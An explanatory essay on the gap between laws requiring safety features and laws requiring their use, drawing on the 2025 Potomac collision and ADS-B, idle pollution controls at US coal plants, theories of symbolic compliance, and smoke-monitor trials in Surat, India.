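# Requiring a safety feature to exist versus requiring that it be used

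## What is the difference between requiring a safety feature and requiring its use?

Many safety laws require a product to have a certain feature, such as a recorder, an alarm or a stop button. Fewer require anyone to switch the feature on, read what it produces or respond to it. A *capability mandate* is a legal duty that a product or organisation have a feature, whether or not anyone uses it. A *use mandate* is a legal duty to operate, read or act on a feature in stated circumstances. A legislature that writes a capability mandate may still expect the benefits of use. The gap between having a feature and using it has become a practical problem in aviation, pollution control, policing, road safety and, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI).

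### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on board died. Much of the argument that followed was about Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. ADS-B In receives the broadcasts of other aircraft and usually shows them on a cockpit display, in some systems with a spoken alert. US rules have required ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace since 1 January 2020. No rule requires ADS-B In, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to encourage instead.

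The helicopter carried ADS-B Out but was not broadcasting. Press reports, including Funk's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026), have generally given security as the reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that policy excused the helicopter from broadcasting, but that wrong settings would have prevented it from doing so anyway.

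The federal rule already requires use. Anyone operating an aircraft that has ADS-B Out must keep it transmitting at all times, except on sensitive government missions with FAA authorisation or when air traffic control directs otherwise. The Army brigade's standing procedures classified training flights to mission sites as sensitive. This flight, a pilot's annual evaluation, was included, so the crew had no duty to broadcast. The same procedures required crews on such flights to use older transponder modes and not to change modes in the air.

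The crew seems to have tried to broadcast anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, the transponder changed to Mode S, which its ADS-B function requires. The NTSB thinks the crew likely made the change so that controllers and other aircraft could see them better. No ADS-B signal went out, and investigators later found the broadcast function off and the wrong time source selected. (The NTSB's summary describes the transponder's setting as "ON", which may refer to a different control.) The helicopter had no record of any ADS-B broadcast since the Army installed the unit in April 2023, so at least one of the settings was probably wrong from the start. A functional check after installation should have caught this but did not. The transponder also had a broken solder joint from manufacturing, which made it send the wrong aircraft address but did not cause the missing ADS-B signal.

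Eight of the battalion's 25 helicopters, including the accident aircraft, had no recent history of broadcasting. On the other seven, the broadcast function was on, but the time source was set to code 153 instead of the required 059. These seven had broadcast for a while after installation, then stopped on various dates between May and December 2023. McKenny (2026) told the board, in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, that the Army did not know about the problem. The Army had no recurring check that would have revealed it. Its work order for the new transponders gave their purpose as meeting an FAA mandate. The result is close to *paper compliance*, which means meeting the wording of a rule without changing the risk it addresses, although here it seems to have happened by accident.

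The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcast from the helicopter did not contribute to this accident. The controller already had the helicopter on radar, and the jet had no ADS-B In, the equipment that receives such broadcasts. In the NTSB's simulation, ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before impact, each time with a direction to look ("Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending"). It would have done so even though the helicopter was not broadcasting, because ground stations rebroadcast the positions of aircraft that they track by radar. The crew heard only "Traffic, traffic", 19 seconds before impact, from an older collision-avoidance system called TCAS. TCAS also issues instructions to climb or descend, but by design it withholds them below 900 feet during descent.

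The simulation is limited because no certified ADS-B In product existed for that model of jet, and a reconstruction of alerts cannot show what two busy pilots would have done with them. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy has gone further, saying that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision.

In a sense, the helicopter's crew had ADS-B In. They carried two tablets with a navigation app, and recorded data show that at least one was connected to a portable ADS-B receiver during the flight. The app could have produced an alert about the jet 48 seconds before the collision. But pilots in the unit usually strapped the tablets to their thighs, and they told investigators that they did not watch them on the low-level routes around Washington because the flying was too demanding. Their helmets could not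 receive the tablet's sound, and the cabin was too loud to hear it otherwise. This helicopter might well have passed inspection under a rule that required only equipment that can receive ADS-B.

### "Capable" or "operating"

The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). After the collision, each chamber of Congress wrote its own bill. The Senate's ROTOR Act, which passed unanimously in December 2025, required ADS-B In wherever the rules already require ADS-B Out. The House's ALERT Act, as introduced, required certain "covered aircraft" to carry technology "capable" of receiving ADS-B signals.

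On 26 February 2026 the NTSB (2026) released a letter declining to support the ALERT Act in that form. On this clause, the NTSB wrote that there is "a big difference between mandating ADS-B In be operational" and requiring technology capable of it. It said the wording might be a drafting error. It also had objections that rewording the clause would not have resolved. In most of the airspace concerned, the bill covered only turbine-powered civil aircraft. Most other civil aircraft would have needed the equipment only near busier airports. The FAA's final rule would also have had to adopt whatever a negotiating committee recommended.

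The word "capable" matters because many useless arrangements satisfy it, such as a receiver left in a bag or a display that the pilot has turned off. The NTSB's recommendation also concerns equipment, but it calls for ADS-B In with a cockpit display "configured to provide alerting audible to the pilot and/or flight crew", a standard the tablets in the Black Hawk would not have met. Pilots can hear such an alert without choosing to look at the display, so this equipment rule would achieve part of what a use mandate would.

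The Pentagon was concerned about security because anyone with a receiver can pick up an ADS-B broadcast, so an aircraft that broadcasts on a secret mission reveals its position. An agreement between the FAA and the Defense Department in May 2024 therefore provided for a list of aircraft that would go without ADS-B Out, some of them for operational security. The argument is strong for secret missions but much weaker for a training flight through crowded airspace. It also applies only to transmitting, since an aircraft doesn't reveal its position by receiving other aircraft's broadcasts. Even so, the military provisions held up the bill the longest. Funk reported that they were still unresolved when Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell announced agreement on the civilian terms on 17 November 2026.

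Negotiators announced a full agreement on 7 December. Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that aircraft subject to the broadcasting rule would also have to be "equipped with and operating" ADS-B In, the receiving half of the system, by the end of 2031. Daleo (2026), in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, likewise describes a mandate to use the technology. The summary in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) has only "equipped with". All three describe a bill, and pilots' eventual duty will depend on the statute and the FAA rule made under it. Larger aircraft would need integrated systems with visible and audible alerts, while some others could use portable devices, which is roughly what the helicopter's crew had.

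The agreement would tighten the existing mandate to use ADS-B Out. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer count as sensitive missions, and this change would seem to cover an annual evaluation like the one on 29 January. The Senate Commerce Committee also lists yearly compliance reviews of agencies that use the exception, audits of the FAA's oversight, and a study comparing use of the exception before and after the change. Congress had not passed the agreement as of 8 December 2026, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026). Once it does, the FAA will have a year to propose the equipment rule. Daleo counted 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations from the accident as still open.

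### From installation to action

A single law can require both that a safety feature exist and that it be used. The FAA's first rule requiring TCAS in large airliners, in 1989, covered both installation and use, and the European Union's AI Act also has provisions of both kinds. A rule that airliners carry flight recorders is a capability mandate if it leaves open whether anyone looks at the data. It is therefore more useful to ask how many of the steps between equipment and safety a duty covers. Someone has to install the feature and switch it on, the feature has to record or transmit correctly, and someone then has to preserve what it produces, read it, understand it and act on it.

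These steps can fail separately, and the NTSB found failures at most of them in this one accident. The jet had no ADS-B In installed. The radar facility that sends arriving aircraft to Reagan National had had a system for spacing traffic by time for at least ten years, and controllers had trained on it, but nobody had activated it. Seven helicopters had ADS-B Out switched on but transmitted nothing. The accident helicopter's flight recorder should have registered each press of the radio key, but investigators found no such data. The board also asked the FAA to notify those involved in a near-collision while the relevant data can still be preserved.

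Safety records can be very good even if nobody reads them. FAA data for January 2018 to February 2025 contained 348 encounters in which an airplane and a helicopter on the two routes in question came within 500 feet of each other, and 4,067 within 1,000 feet. A map of these encounters showed a cluster at the accident site. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to regularly review routes and available data in its statement of probable cause.

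People may read or hear a warning without understanding it. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving instructions to climb or descend, and only one answered correctly. A pilot who does not know the threshold may take the absence of an instruction as reassurance. People who understand a warning may still be unable to act on it. The airline instructed crews in its manual not to maneuver on a "Traffic, traffic" alert alone. In 2023, staff at the radar facility asked for a lower rate of arrivals at the airport. Their manager told investigators that the request had gone no higher because it was "too political".

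A capability mandate only ensures that a safety feature is installed. A use mandate can require any of the later steps, and its effect depends heavily on which one. The ADS-B Out rule requires transmission, but it did not make the Army check that its helicopters were transmitting. Similarly, a rule can require people to keep records without requiring anyone to read them, and even a required review can amount to no more than signing a form.

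### Where the distinction fits among types of regulation

Scholars of regulation usually classify rules differently. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, distinguished three types by the stage of an organisation's work at which the rule intervenes. *Technology-based* regulation prescribes the equipment or method. *Performance-based* regulation sets a result and leaves the means to the organisation. *Management-based* regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage, by requiring the organisation to study its own risks and to write and follow procedures for controlling them.

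This scheme does not separate capability from use. A technology-based rule can require either, since "carry a receiver" and "operate a receiver" prescribe the same technology. Most capability mandates are technology-based. They appeal to regulators because an inspector can confirm in one visit that a device is there, whereas use is behaviour over months or years.

Performance-based rules mostly avoid this problem, provided that the regulator can measure the result. In the airspace around Reagan National, the standard separation between airplanes and helicopters was one and a half miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. If aircraft stay that far apart, it hardly matters how they do it. But no minimum distance applied when a pilot agreed to keep clear of another aircraft by eye, and controllers at the airport relied on this arrangement as their main way of separating helicopters from airplanes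 in good weather. Counting collisions from year to year is no better as a measure, because they are so rare that an operator can run a serious risk for a long time without having one.

Management-based rules have the same problem as equipment rules, because an organisation can have a plan without following it, just as a pilot can carry a tablet without looking at it. An FAA order required annual reviews of helicopter route charts, but the agency could not give the NTSB any documentation that anyone had reviewed the Washington chart. A review would have been a chance to notice that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude could pass about 75 feet below an airplane approaching the runway. The Army had a safety management system, a formal program for finding and controlling hazards, but had not fully put it into practice.

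### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a law requires every system of some type to keep a log, meaning an automatic, time-stamped record of what the system did. Every system has the feature, so compliance with the capability mandate is complete. Operators have switched on 90% of the systems. They preserve 80% of the resulting records, and someone reads 10% of those. Readers recognise half of the problems in what they read, and the organisation acts on 60% of the problems recognised. The share of all problems that someone corrects is then

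0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0216,

or about 2.2%. Out of 1,000 problems, 900 occur on systems with logging on, 720 leave a surviving record, 72 come before a reader, 36 get recognised and about 22 get corrected. The table gives the effect of improving one step at a time.

| Change | Share of problems corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Operators switch on every system | 2.4% |
| Operators preserve every record | 2.7% |
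| The organisation acts on every recognised problem | 3.6% |
| Someone reads half of the records instead of a tenth | 10.8% |

Switching the feature on in every case is the easiest step for a law to require and an inspector to confirm, but it would correct only about two more problems per thousand. Reading half of the records instead of a tenth would multiply the total corrected by five. If people still read only a tenth, no more than 10% of problems could be corrected, even if every other step worked perfectly.

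The multiplication treats each figure as conditional on the step before it. The 50%, for example, is the share of problems that readers recognise in the records they read. The product is therefore exact even if the steps are not independent. It is less safe to assume that one figure can change while the others stay the same. Staff who read a tenth of the records may have picked the most suspicious tenth, where problems are easiest to see, and the same staff would probably read faster if they had five times as much to read. If this reduced the share of problems they recognise from 50% to 20%, the organisation would correct 4.3% of problems instead of 10.8%. That is still about twice the original figure, and more than it would achieve by switching the feature on in every case.

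## Why do required safety features go unused?

The simplest reason to leave a safety feature off is that it costs money to run. Coal-fired power plants are a good example because US plants measure their emissions hourly and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Burning coal produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ozone at ground level, where it harms the lungs. *Selective catalytic reduction* (SCR) can remove more than 90% of the NOx. The operator injects a reagent, ammonia or urea, into the exhaust gas ahead of a catalyst, and the reaction leaves nitrogen and water. But each ton of NOx removed uses up reagent, and the catalyst wears out.

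Since 1999, a series of trading programmes has limited summer nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from power plants in the eastern states. A plant must hand in one allowance for each ton it emits between May and September, and it can buy extra allowances or sell spare ones. These programmes never required selective catalytic reduction (SCR), but they made it worth building. McNevin (2016), in *Recent increases in nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from coal-fired electric generating units*, counted 250 coal-fired units with SCR in 2014, up from 6 in 1998.

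By then many owners had cut back on using SCR. Among the 200 largest emitters, the average emission rate of the units with SCR doubled during the trading programme that ran from 2009 to 2014. In 2014 these units emitted, on average, 3.3 times as much NOx for the same amount of fuel as in their best summer. One unit emitted 0.381 pounds per million British thermal units of heat (lb/mmBtu) before it had SCR. Its rate fell to 0.047 in 2003 but was back up to 0.411 in 2014. McNevin estimated the avoidable emissions at more than 290,000 tons over five summers. Comparing each unit with its best summer probably sets the standard a little too high, since a newly built SCR can perform better than its owner can sustain. EPA's *EGU NOX Mitigation Strategies Proposed Rule TSD* (2015) uses the second-best summer for this reason.

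### The running-cost rule

Suppose that an operator cares only about money. Removing one more ton of NOx costs *c*. It also frees an allowance worth *p*, which the operator can sell or no longer has to buy. If the law penalises leaving the control off, removing the ton also avoids an expected penalty of *qF*, where *q* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is its size per ton. The operator therefore runs the control when

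c < p + qF

The rule does not include the cost of building the SCR, because the owner has spent that money whether or not the SCR runs.

In 2015, EPA estimated that a plant already running its SCR at part strength would pay about $500 for each additional ton of NOx removed, essentially all of it for reagent. Restarting an idle SCR costs more because the owner must also resume paying for catalyst, fans and staff. EPA estimated that cost at about $700 a ton for a boiler with very high NOx, and less than $1,300 a ton for 223 of the 249 units it assessed.

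At the end of July 2015, the broker Evolution Markets (2015) quoted summer allowances at $275 to $300. A Pennsylvania plant also needed an annual allowance for the same ton, at $145 to $155, so *p* was between $420 and $455. The broker's quotes from a month earlier add up to only $320 to $380.

| Situation in July 2015 | c | p | Expected penalty (qF) needed to make running pay |
|---|---|---|---|
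| SCR partly running | $500 | $420–455 | $45–80 |
| SCR idle, boiler with very high NOx | $700 | $420–455 | $245–280 |
| SCR idle, cost near the top of EPA's range | $1,300 | $420–455 | $845–880 |

An owner with enough allowances could leave the SCR off without breaking any trading rule, so the expected penalty, *qF*, was zero under these programmes. On these figures, none of the three plants would have run its SCR fully. If a regulator had penalised idle controls but caught only one case in twenty, the plant in the middle row would have needed to face a penalty of at least $4,900 a ton to make running its SCR fully worthwhile.

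The comparison in the first row is close enough that the price of the reagent, ammonia, could change the result. Removing a ton of NOx takes about 0.57 tons of ammonia, so EPA's estimate of $500 per ton of NOx implies an ammonia price of about $880 a ton. McNevin, using Geological Survey data, gives an average of about $470 for recent years. At that price, the reagent would cost about $270 per ton of NOx, and full operation would have paid for itself. But EPA's $500 leaves out the extra catalyst that fuller operation requires. EPA's *EGU NOX Mitigation Strategies Final Rule TSD* (2023) includes it and raises the estimate to $900.

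McNevin assumes that removing a ton of NOx takes a ton of ammonia, apparently by treating equal numbers of molecules as equal weights. This makes running an SCR look more expensive than it was. His main conclusion still holds, because the two allowances together cost less than $100 from August 2011 to the end of 2014.

Allowances were cheap because there were too many of them. EPA issued about 628,000 for the summer of 2015, and plants emitted about 463,000 tons, according to Evolution Markets' *Market Update* (2016). A trading programme limits total emissions and lets owners find the cheapest way to stay under the limit, and total summer NOx did fall over these years as gas replaced coal. An economist could therefore argue that the programme worked and that idle SCRs only show that the limit was too loose. But a limit on the whole summer's emissions does not control where or on which days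 plants emit, and ozone is worst on hot days and downwind of large sources. McNevin proposes keeping trading but adding limits on each plant's emission rate. In terms of the rule, this would make *qF* greater than zero.

### Pennsylvania and its neighbours

For Pennsylvania's plants, both *p* and *qF* rose in 2017. EPA cut the summer allowances for 22 states by about 48%, and by mid-May the price of a summer allowance alone had reached $750, according to Evolution Markets' *Market Update* (2017). A state limit of 0.12 lb/mmBtu, averaged over 30 days, also took effect that year for units with SCR, but it applied only under certain operating conditions.

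EPA's *Analysis of Ozone Season NOX Emissions Data for Coal-Fired EGUs* (2020) compared units with SCR in Pennsylvania and three nearby states. The table gives their average summer emission rates in lb/mmBtu.

| Year | Pennsylvania | Maryland | Delaware | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.252 | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.117 |
| 2016 | 0.233 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.111 |
| 2017 | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.084 | 0.112 |
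| 2018 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.112 |
| 2019 | 0.130 | 0.060 | 0.082 | 0.108 |

Pennsylvania's rate fell by more than half in one year. Building an SCR takes well over a year, so most of the fall must have come from owners making better use of equipment they already had. EPA could not tell whether the price or the state limit contributed more, because both changed at once. Maryland's plants also faced a tighter federal budget in 2017, but their rate hardly moved because they had little room to improve. Maryland already had a nearly pure use mandate. Since May 2015, it had required owners to operate and optimise their installed controls whenever they burned coal during the ozone season. EPA's table starts in the same year, so it cannot show how much that rule lowered Maryland's rate.

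Emissions can be high even when nobody has turned the SCR down, because the catalyst needs heat and the exhaust may be too cool for the reaction at low output. As coal lost market share to gas, many coal plants spent fewer hours near full power. At Cheswick, near Pittsburgh, hours shifted from 70–90% of maximum heat input towards 30–40%, where the unit's emission rate had always been higher. Its average rate could therefore rise even if its operators ran the SCR as before.

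To allow for this, EPA sorted each unit's hours into ten bands of heat input and compared emission rates within each band. Running patterns do not fully explain the rates. Between 40% and 70% of maximum heat input, Conemaugh's two units had fairly low rates in 2018 and much higher, more variable rates in 2019, and EPA did not establish why. Together with two units at Keystone, they emitted 6,215 tons in the summer of 2019, more than the other 35 units in the study combined.

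Pennsylvania's limit also applied only when the gas entering the SCR was at 600°F or hotter. Some exemption for low temperatures is reasonable, since the chemistry requires it, but an operator could escape this limit by running slightly cooler. Partly for that reason, a federal appeals court threw out EPA's approval of the limit in *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2020).

A stricter federal rule is now on hold. EPA's Good Neighbor Plan of March 2023 would have limited NOx from power plants and some factories in 23 states, using backstop limits on emission rates as well as tradable allowances. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Air Transport Rules*, the Supreme Court suspended the plan in June 2024, and EPA announced in March 2025 that it would roll it back. In January 2026 the agency proposed approving eight states' own plans instead, and said in *Proposed Approval of State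 Plans to Address Cross-State Transport* (2026) that it would act separately on the remaining states that year. The Harvard programme's timeline, which runs to July 2026, lists no final decision on either.

EPA has kept two earlier trading rules in force in the meantime, so many plants still need allowances. In 2025 the main type of summer allowance traded at $800 to $900, according to Xpansiv's *CSAPR Seasonal NOx Market Report* (2026). In 2023, EPA estimated that it costs $900 a ton to run a partly running SCR harder and $1,600 a ton to restart an idle one, in 2016 dollars. At these prices, many owners would be nearly indifferent to running an SCR harder, and few would restart an idle one to save on allowances. EPA thinks most units with room to improve already run their SCRs to some extent.

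### Causes inside the organisation

Using most safety features has no market price. For these features, *p* can stand for whatever the operator gains from using them, and *c* can include time, attention and irritation as well as money. Under a pure capability mandate, *qF* is zero for anyone who installs the feature but doesn't use it, so even a small *c* may be enough to keep it off.

False alarms raise *c* and lower *p* together. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls the neglect of automated systems "disuse" and names false alarms as a common cause. Even an accurate monitor can give many false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a monitor makes 100,000 checks, 100 of which involve real danger. If it detects 99 of the 100 and gives a false alarm in 2% of the safe cases, it produces 99 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are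 real.

In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about 90% of participants answered a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true. Someone who did the same with this monitor, and could not tell true alarms from false ones, would answer about 5 of the 99 true alarms. The monitor detects 99% of dangers, but the person using it would deal with only about 5% of them.

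The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, estimated in 2013 that 85 to 99% of hospital alarm signals require no clinical intervention. It had received reports of 80 deaths in alarm-related events over three and a half years.

People may respond to false alarms by switching the alarm off. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at night. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that the setting was deliberate and in line with accepted maritime practice. This defence has some merit, since a crew that hears an alarm every night will learn to sleep through it. But the setting meant that someone had to sound the alarm by hand in an emergency.

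On the rig, the people who found the alarm a nuisance could also silence it. A similar problem arises when a feature monitors the people who control it. Factory owners in Surat, India, were responsible for the monitors that measured their own smoke, and some diesel carmakers used a *defeat device*, a design element that weakens a safeguard in ordinary use but leaves it working during tests. Even an honest owner will rarely make it a priority to repair a recorder that can only get them into trouble.

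Regulators can change this incentive without operating the equipment themselves. US power plants run their own emission monitors, but when a monitor fails, the plant must report substitute figures. According to EPA, these are usually close to actual emissions but sometimes much higher, up to the most the unit could emit. Since the plant needs an allowance for every ton it reports, a broken monitor can cost it money. In EPA's data for the four states, plants reported substitute figures for only 0.44% of hours. The substitution rule may not be the only reason, but it removes the usual advantage of having no record.

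The party that bears the burden of using a feature is often not the one that benefits. Pennsylvania's plant owners pay for reagent, while much of the cleaner air goes to people in downwind states, who are neither the plants' customers nor Pennsylvania voters. That benefit does not enter *p*, however large it is. Broadcasting an aircraft's position helps other pilots at least as much as the one who transmits. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because drivers long left seat belts unfastened even though the belts mainly protect the wearer.

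Sometimes a feature goes unused because nobody is responsible for checking that it works, even though nobody objects to using it. This seems to describe the Army helicopters that had stopped broadcasting before the Potomac collision. A capability mandate encourages this problem because the purchaser's task ends once the equipment is in place, and the rule does not assign anyone to check it afterward. Higher penalties may do little here, since *qF* affects only people who know they have a decision to make.

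### Theories of symbolic compliance

Under the running-cost rule, disuse is a decision about a particular device. Sociologists have asked more broadly why organisations set up offices, policies and procedures that have little effect on their work, and why outsiders accept them. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan answered that organisations need legitimacy as well as efficiency. A school or hospital keeps its funding and public trust partly by having the departments and procedures that people expect. These may not suit the work, so the organisation *decouples* its formal structure from its work, keeping the structure for outsiders to see and letting staff carry on largely as before. To keep the gap hidden, managers assume that everyone is acting in good faith and avoid close inspection.

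Their paper is theoretical, but researchers can test its predictions. If the theory is right, organisations will adopt a safety structure when others like them have it, whether or not they have the problem it addresses. The gap between structure and practice will be widest where results are hard to measure, and organisations will resist measurement more than they resist the structure itself. Idle SCRs are a poor example of this decoupling because their owners reported emissions every hour and did not have to pretend that the equipment was running. When running it began to pay, or the law began to require it, most of Pennsylvania's excess emissions disappeared within a year. The theory should better explain something like an ethics committee, whose effect nobody can measure directly.

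Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) used a survey of 346 US organisations to study how employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination without defining it clearly, regulated procedures more than results, and was weakly enforced. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and written rules, which showed effort but left managers much of their discretion. Edelman's theory predicts more of this *symbolic compliance* where a statute is vague and regulators have trouble observing results, so a clear numerical limit checked by a meter should produce less of it.

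In later work, Edelman predicted that once most employers have a grievance procedure, judges may begin to treat having one as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether it works. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues examined federal discrimination rulings from the 1960s to the 1990s and found that this deference had increased. If the pattern is general, courts can turn a duty to use a safety feature into a duty only to have it, without any change to the statute, and compliance on paper would then be enough to win a case.

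Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors cannot watch all the work, so they increasingly check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure the public without producing much knowledge of the work. If he is right, organisations will reshape their activities to leave an auditable trail, and a scandal will lead to demands for more auditing even when auditors had approved the organisation concerned.

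Power thought auditing could go wrong in two opposite ways. An organisation may *decouple* the audit by giving it to a separate office whose documents everyone else ignores. Or the audit may *colonise* the organisation, so that professionals spend their time on whatever the auditors count. Under colonisation, staff comply with a use mandate by keeping the records, holding the reviews and signing the forms, but the work may still be no safer. Power's argument rests mainly on interpretation and British examples, so it is more useful for identifying this risk than for estimating how often it occurs.

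Symbolic structures can acquire substance, as Edelman herself acknowledged, although all three theories can make them sound permanently empty. For example, an employer may create an equal-opportunity office for appearances, but the person who runs it may believe in the job, learn the law and find allies. Employees can also hold management to a promise it made mainly for outsiders.

There is some evidence that tasks are more likely to get done when particular people are responsible for them. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private workplaces over three decades. Those that assigned responsibility for diversity, through dedicated staff, committees or plans, later had the broadest increases in the share of women and minorities in management. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did much less. The workplaces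 chose their own programmes, however, so the employers that assigned responsibility may have been more committed to diversity in the first place.

Outside pressure seems to matter too. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and if the promise was not made under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

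## When does a mandatory recorder change behaviour?

Regulators cannot watch a chimney, a police patrol or a cockpit all day, so many laws require a recorder instead. A recorder can improve safety because the people it records may behave better when someone could check, or because other people may learn from the record and change procedures, designs or training. The clearest evidence on behaviour comes from Surat, an industrial city in western India, where researchers tested the same kind of recorder twice, first with weak consequences and then with charges based on its readings.

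### Smoke monitors in Surat

Most of Surat's larger factories are textile plants, and many burn coal or lignite. Indian rules typically limit the particulate matter (dust and soot) in their chimney gas to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Inspectors used to check this by occasionally taking a sample by hand. A continuous emissions monitor sits in the chimney and sends readings to the regulator over the internet. In Surat it cost a plant roughly $2,800 to $4,200.

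In *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020) studied 373 plants that the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, had ordered to install monitors. At the start, more than 70% of the plants exceeded the emissions limit. A lottery decided which plants had to install monitors first, except for 11 pilot plants. The researchers compared 141 plants with an early deadline to 139 with the last deadline. By June 2019, 97% of the early plants were sending readings to the regulator, and none of the late plants were.

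The law did not let the regulator punish a plant for what its monitor recorded, because only a sample taken by hand counted as evidence. The regulator therefore used the readings to decide whom to warn. Each week it listed the five worst of the plants over the limit, and each received a text message and an email. A plant on the list for two weeks in a row got a letter, and after three weeks it had to attend a meeting. After four weeks an inspector visited and took a sample. If the sample was over the limit, the regulator issued a formal notice, which could end in closure. A parallel list covered plants that sent too little data.

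The early plants did not emit detectably less than the late ones. Their final samples averaged about 20 milligrams lower, with a margin of error of about 56 either way, which is too wide to rule out a large reduction. But in an analysis using logarithms, which gives less weight to a few very dirty plants, the early plants emitted about 5% more, and a reduction of more than about 14% was unlikely. Trained observers also graded the darkness of the smoke from outside the plants and found no difference.

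Weak warnings may explain much of this. About 110 plants were eventually reporting, but only the five worst received warnings, however far the others were over the limit. A plant could also avoid inspection by staying off the list for one week in four. Inspections under the scheme began only in September 2018 and the final survey began that December, so plants had little time to learn that bad readings could have consequences.

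Another possible explanation is that the monitors did work. EPIC, a University of Chicago energy policy institute, reports in its summary of the trial that the regulator sent more letters and warnings to plants with monitors, and that the average concentration of pollution across the whole sample fell from 338 milligrams to 185. EPIC suggests that the late plants may have cleaned up early because they expected their emissions to become visible soon. If so, both groups changed, and comparing them would not show the monitors' effect.

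The late plants were preparing for monitoring, since 40% of them had installed a monitor by the end of the trial. But a plant can install a monitor without cutting its pollution, and pollution can fall over four years for many reasons. The trial had no group of plants that expected never to have a monitor, so it cannot show whether expecting one led the late plants to pollute less.

### Putting a price on the readings

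In the later trial, every plant had to have a monitor. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved the same regulator and 318 large plants in and around Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to a new emissions market, while the other 156 stayed under the old rules, which still allowed penalties based only on samples taken by hand.

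The market worked much like the American trading programmes for nitrogen oxides, with a cap on the 162 plants' total emissions of particulate matter. The regulator gave out 80% of the permits free and offered the rest at auction. Each permit covered one kilogram and expired at the end of a four-to-six-week period, when the regulator compared each plant's permits with its monitor readings. A plant that was short paid 200 rupees for each missing kilogram, while permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees. The regulator took the fine from a deposit the plant had paid in advance.

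The regulator enforced this from the start. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms but held permits for only 1,456. It had also failed to pay its deposit, so the regulator ordered it to close. The plant paid the deposit and a penalty of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost, and reopened two weeks later.

Over ten periods between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the pandemic, plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. Before the market, only 66% of them had met the old concentration limit. These figures are only loosely comparable because they measure compliance with different rules. The 99% figure also counts extra permits that the regulator gave to plants that had closed during the pandemic but still had high estimated emissions. Without those permits, it would be 97%.

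The comparison of emissions is better evidence because both groups had monitors and a lottery had assigned plants to each. Plants in the market emitted 20–30% less than the others, depending on the method used to fill gaps in the data. Part of the reduction came from the cap, which turned out to be stricter than the old limit and which the regulator tightened from 280 tons a month to 170. The trial therefore doesn't show how much a fixed limit enforced through the monitors would have reduced emissions, though it does show that plants with working monitors could have emitted much less than they did under the old rules.

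The plants in the market could have cut their emissions with the equipment they already had. Before the market began, every plant had at least one device for cleaning its smoke, as the law required. In a later survey, plants in the market had spent no more on such devices than plants outside it. They probably reduced emissions by running the equipment more, maintaining it better and changing filters sooner. In the running-cost rule for coal plants, *p* had risen from zero to the price of a permit. Because the monitors ran all day, *q*, the chance of a penalty, also rose close to one for a plant without enough permits.

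India's national mandate still resembles the first trial. Since 2014, the central regulator has told 17 highly polluting industries to install monitors. Mallya, Kumar and Elango (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of India's Industrial Emission Monitoring Systems*, report that regulators still had no legal power to issue a notice of non-compliance based on the readings. The central regulator did enforce installation, however, and in 2017 it sent closure or warning notices to 1,033 industries that had not installed or connected a monitor.

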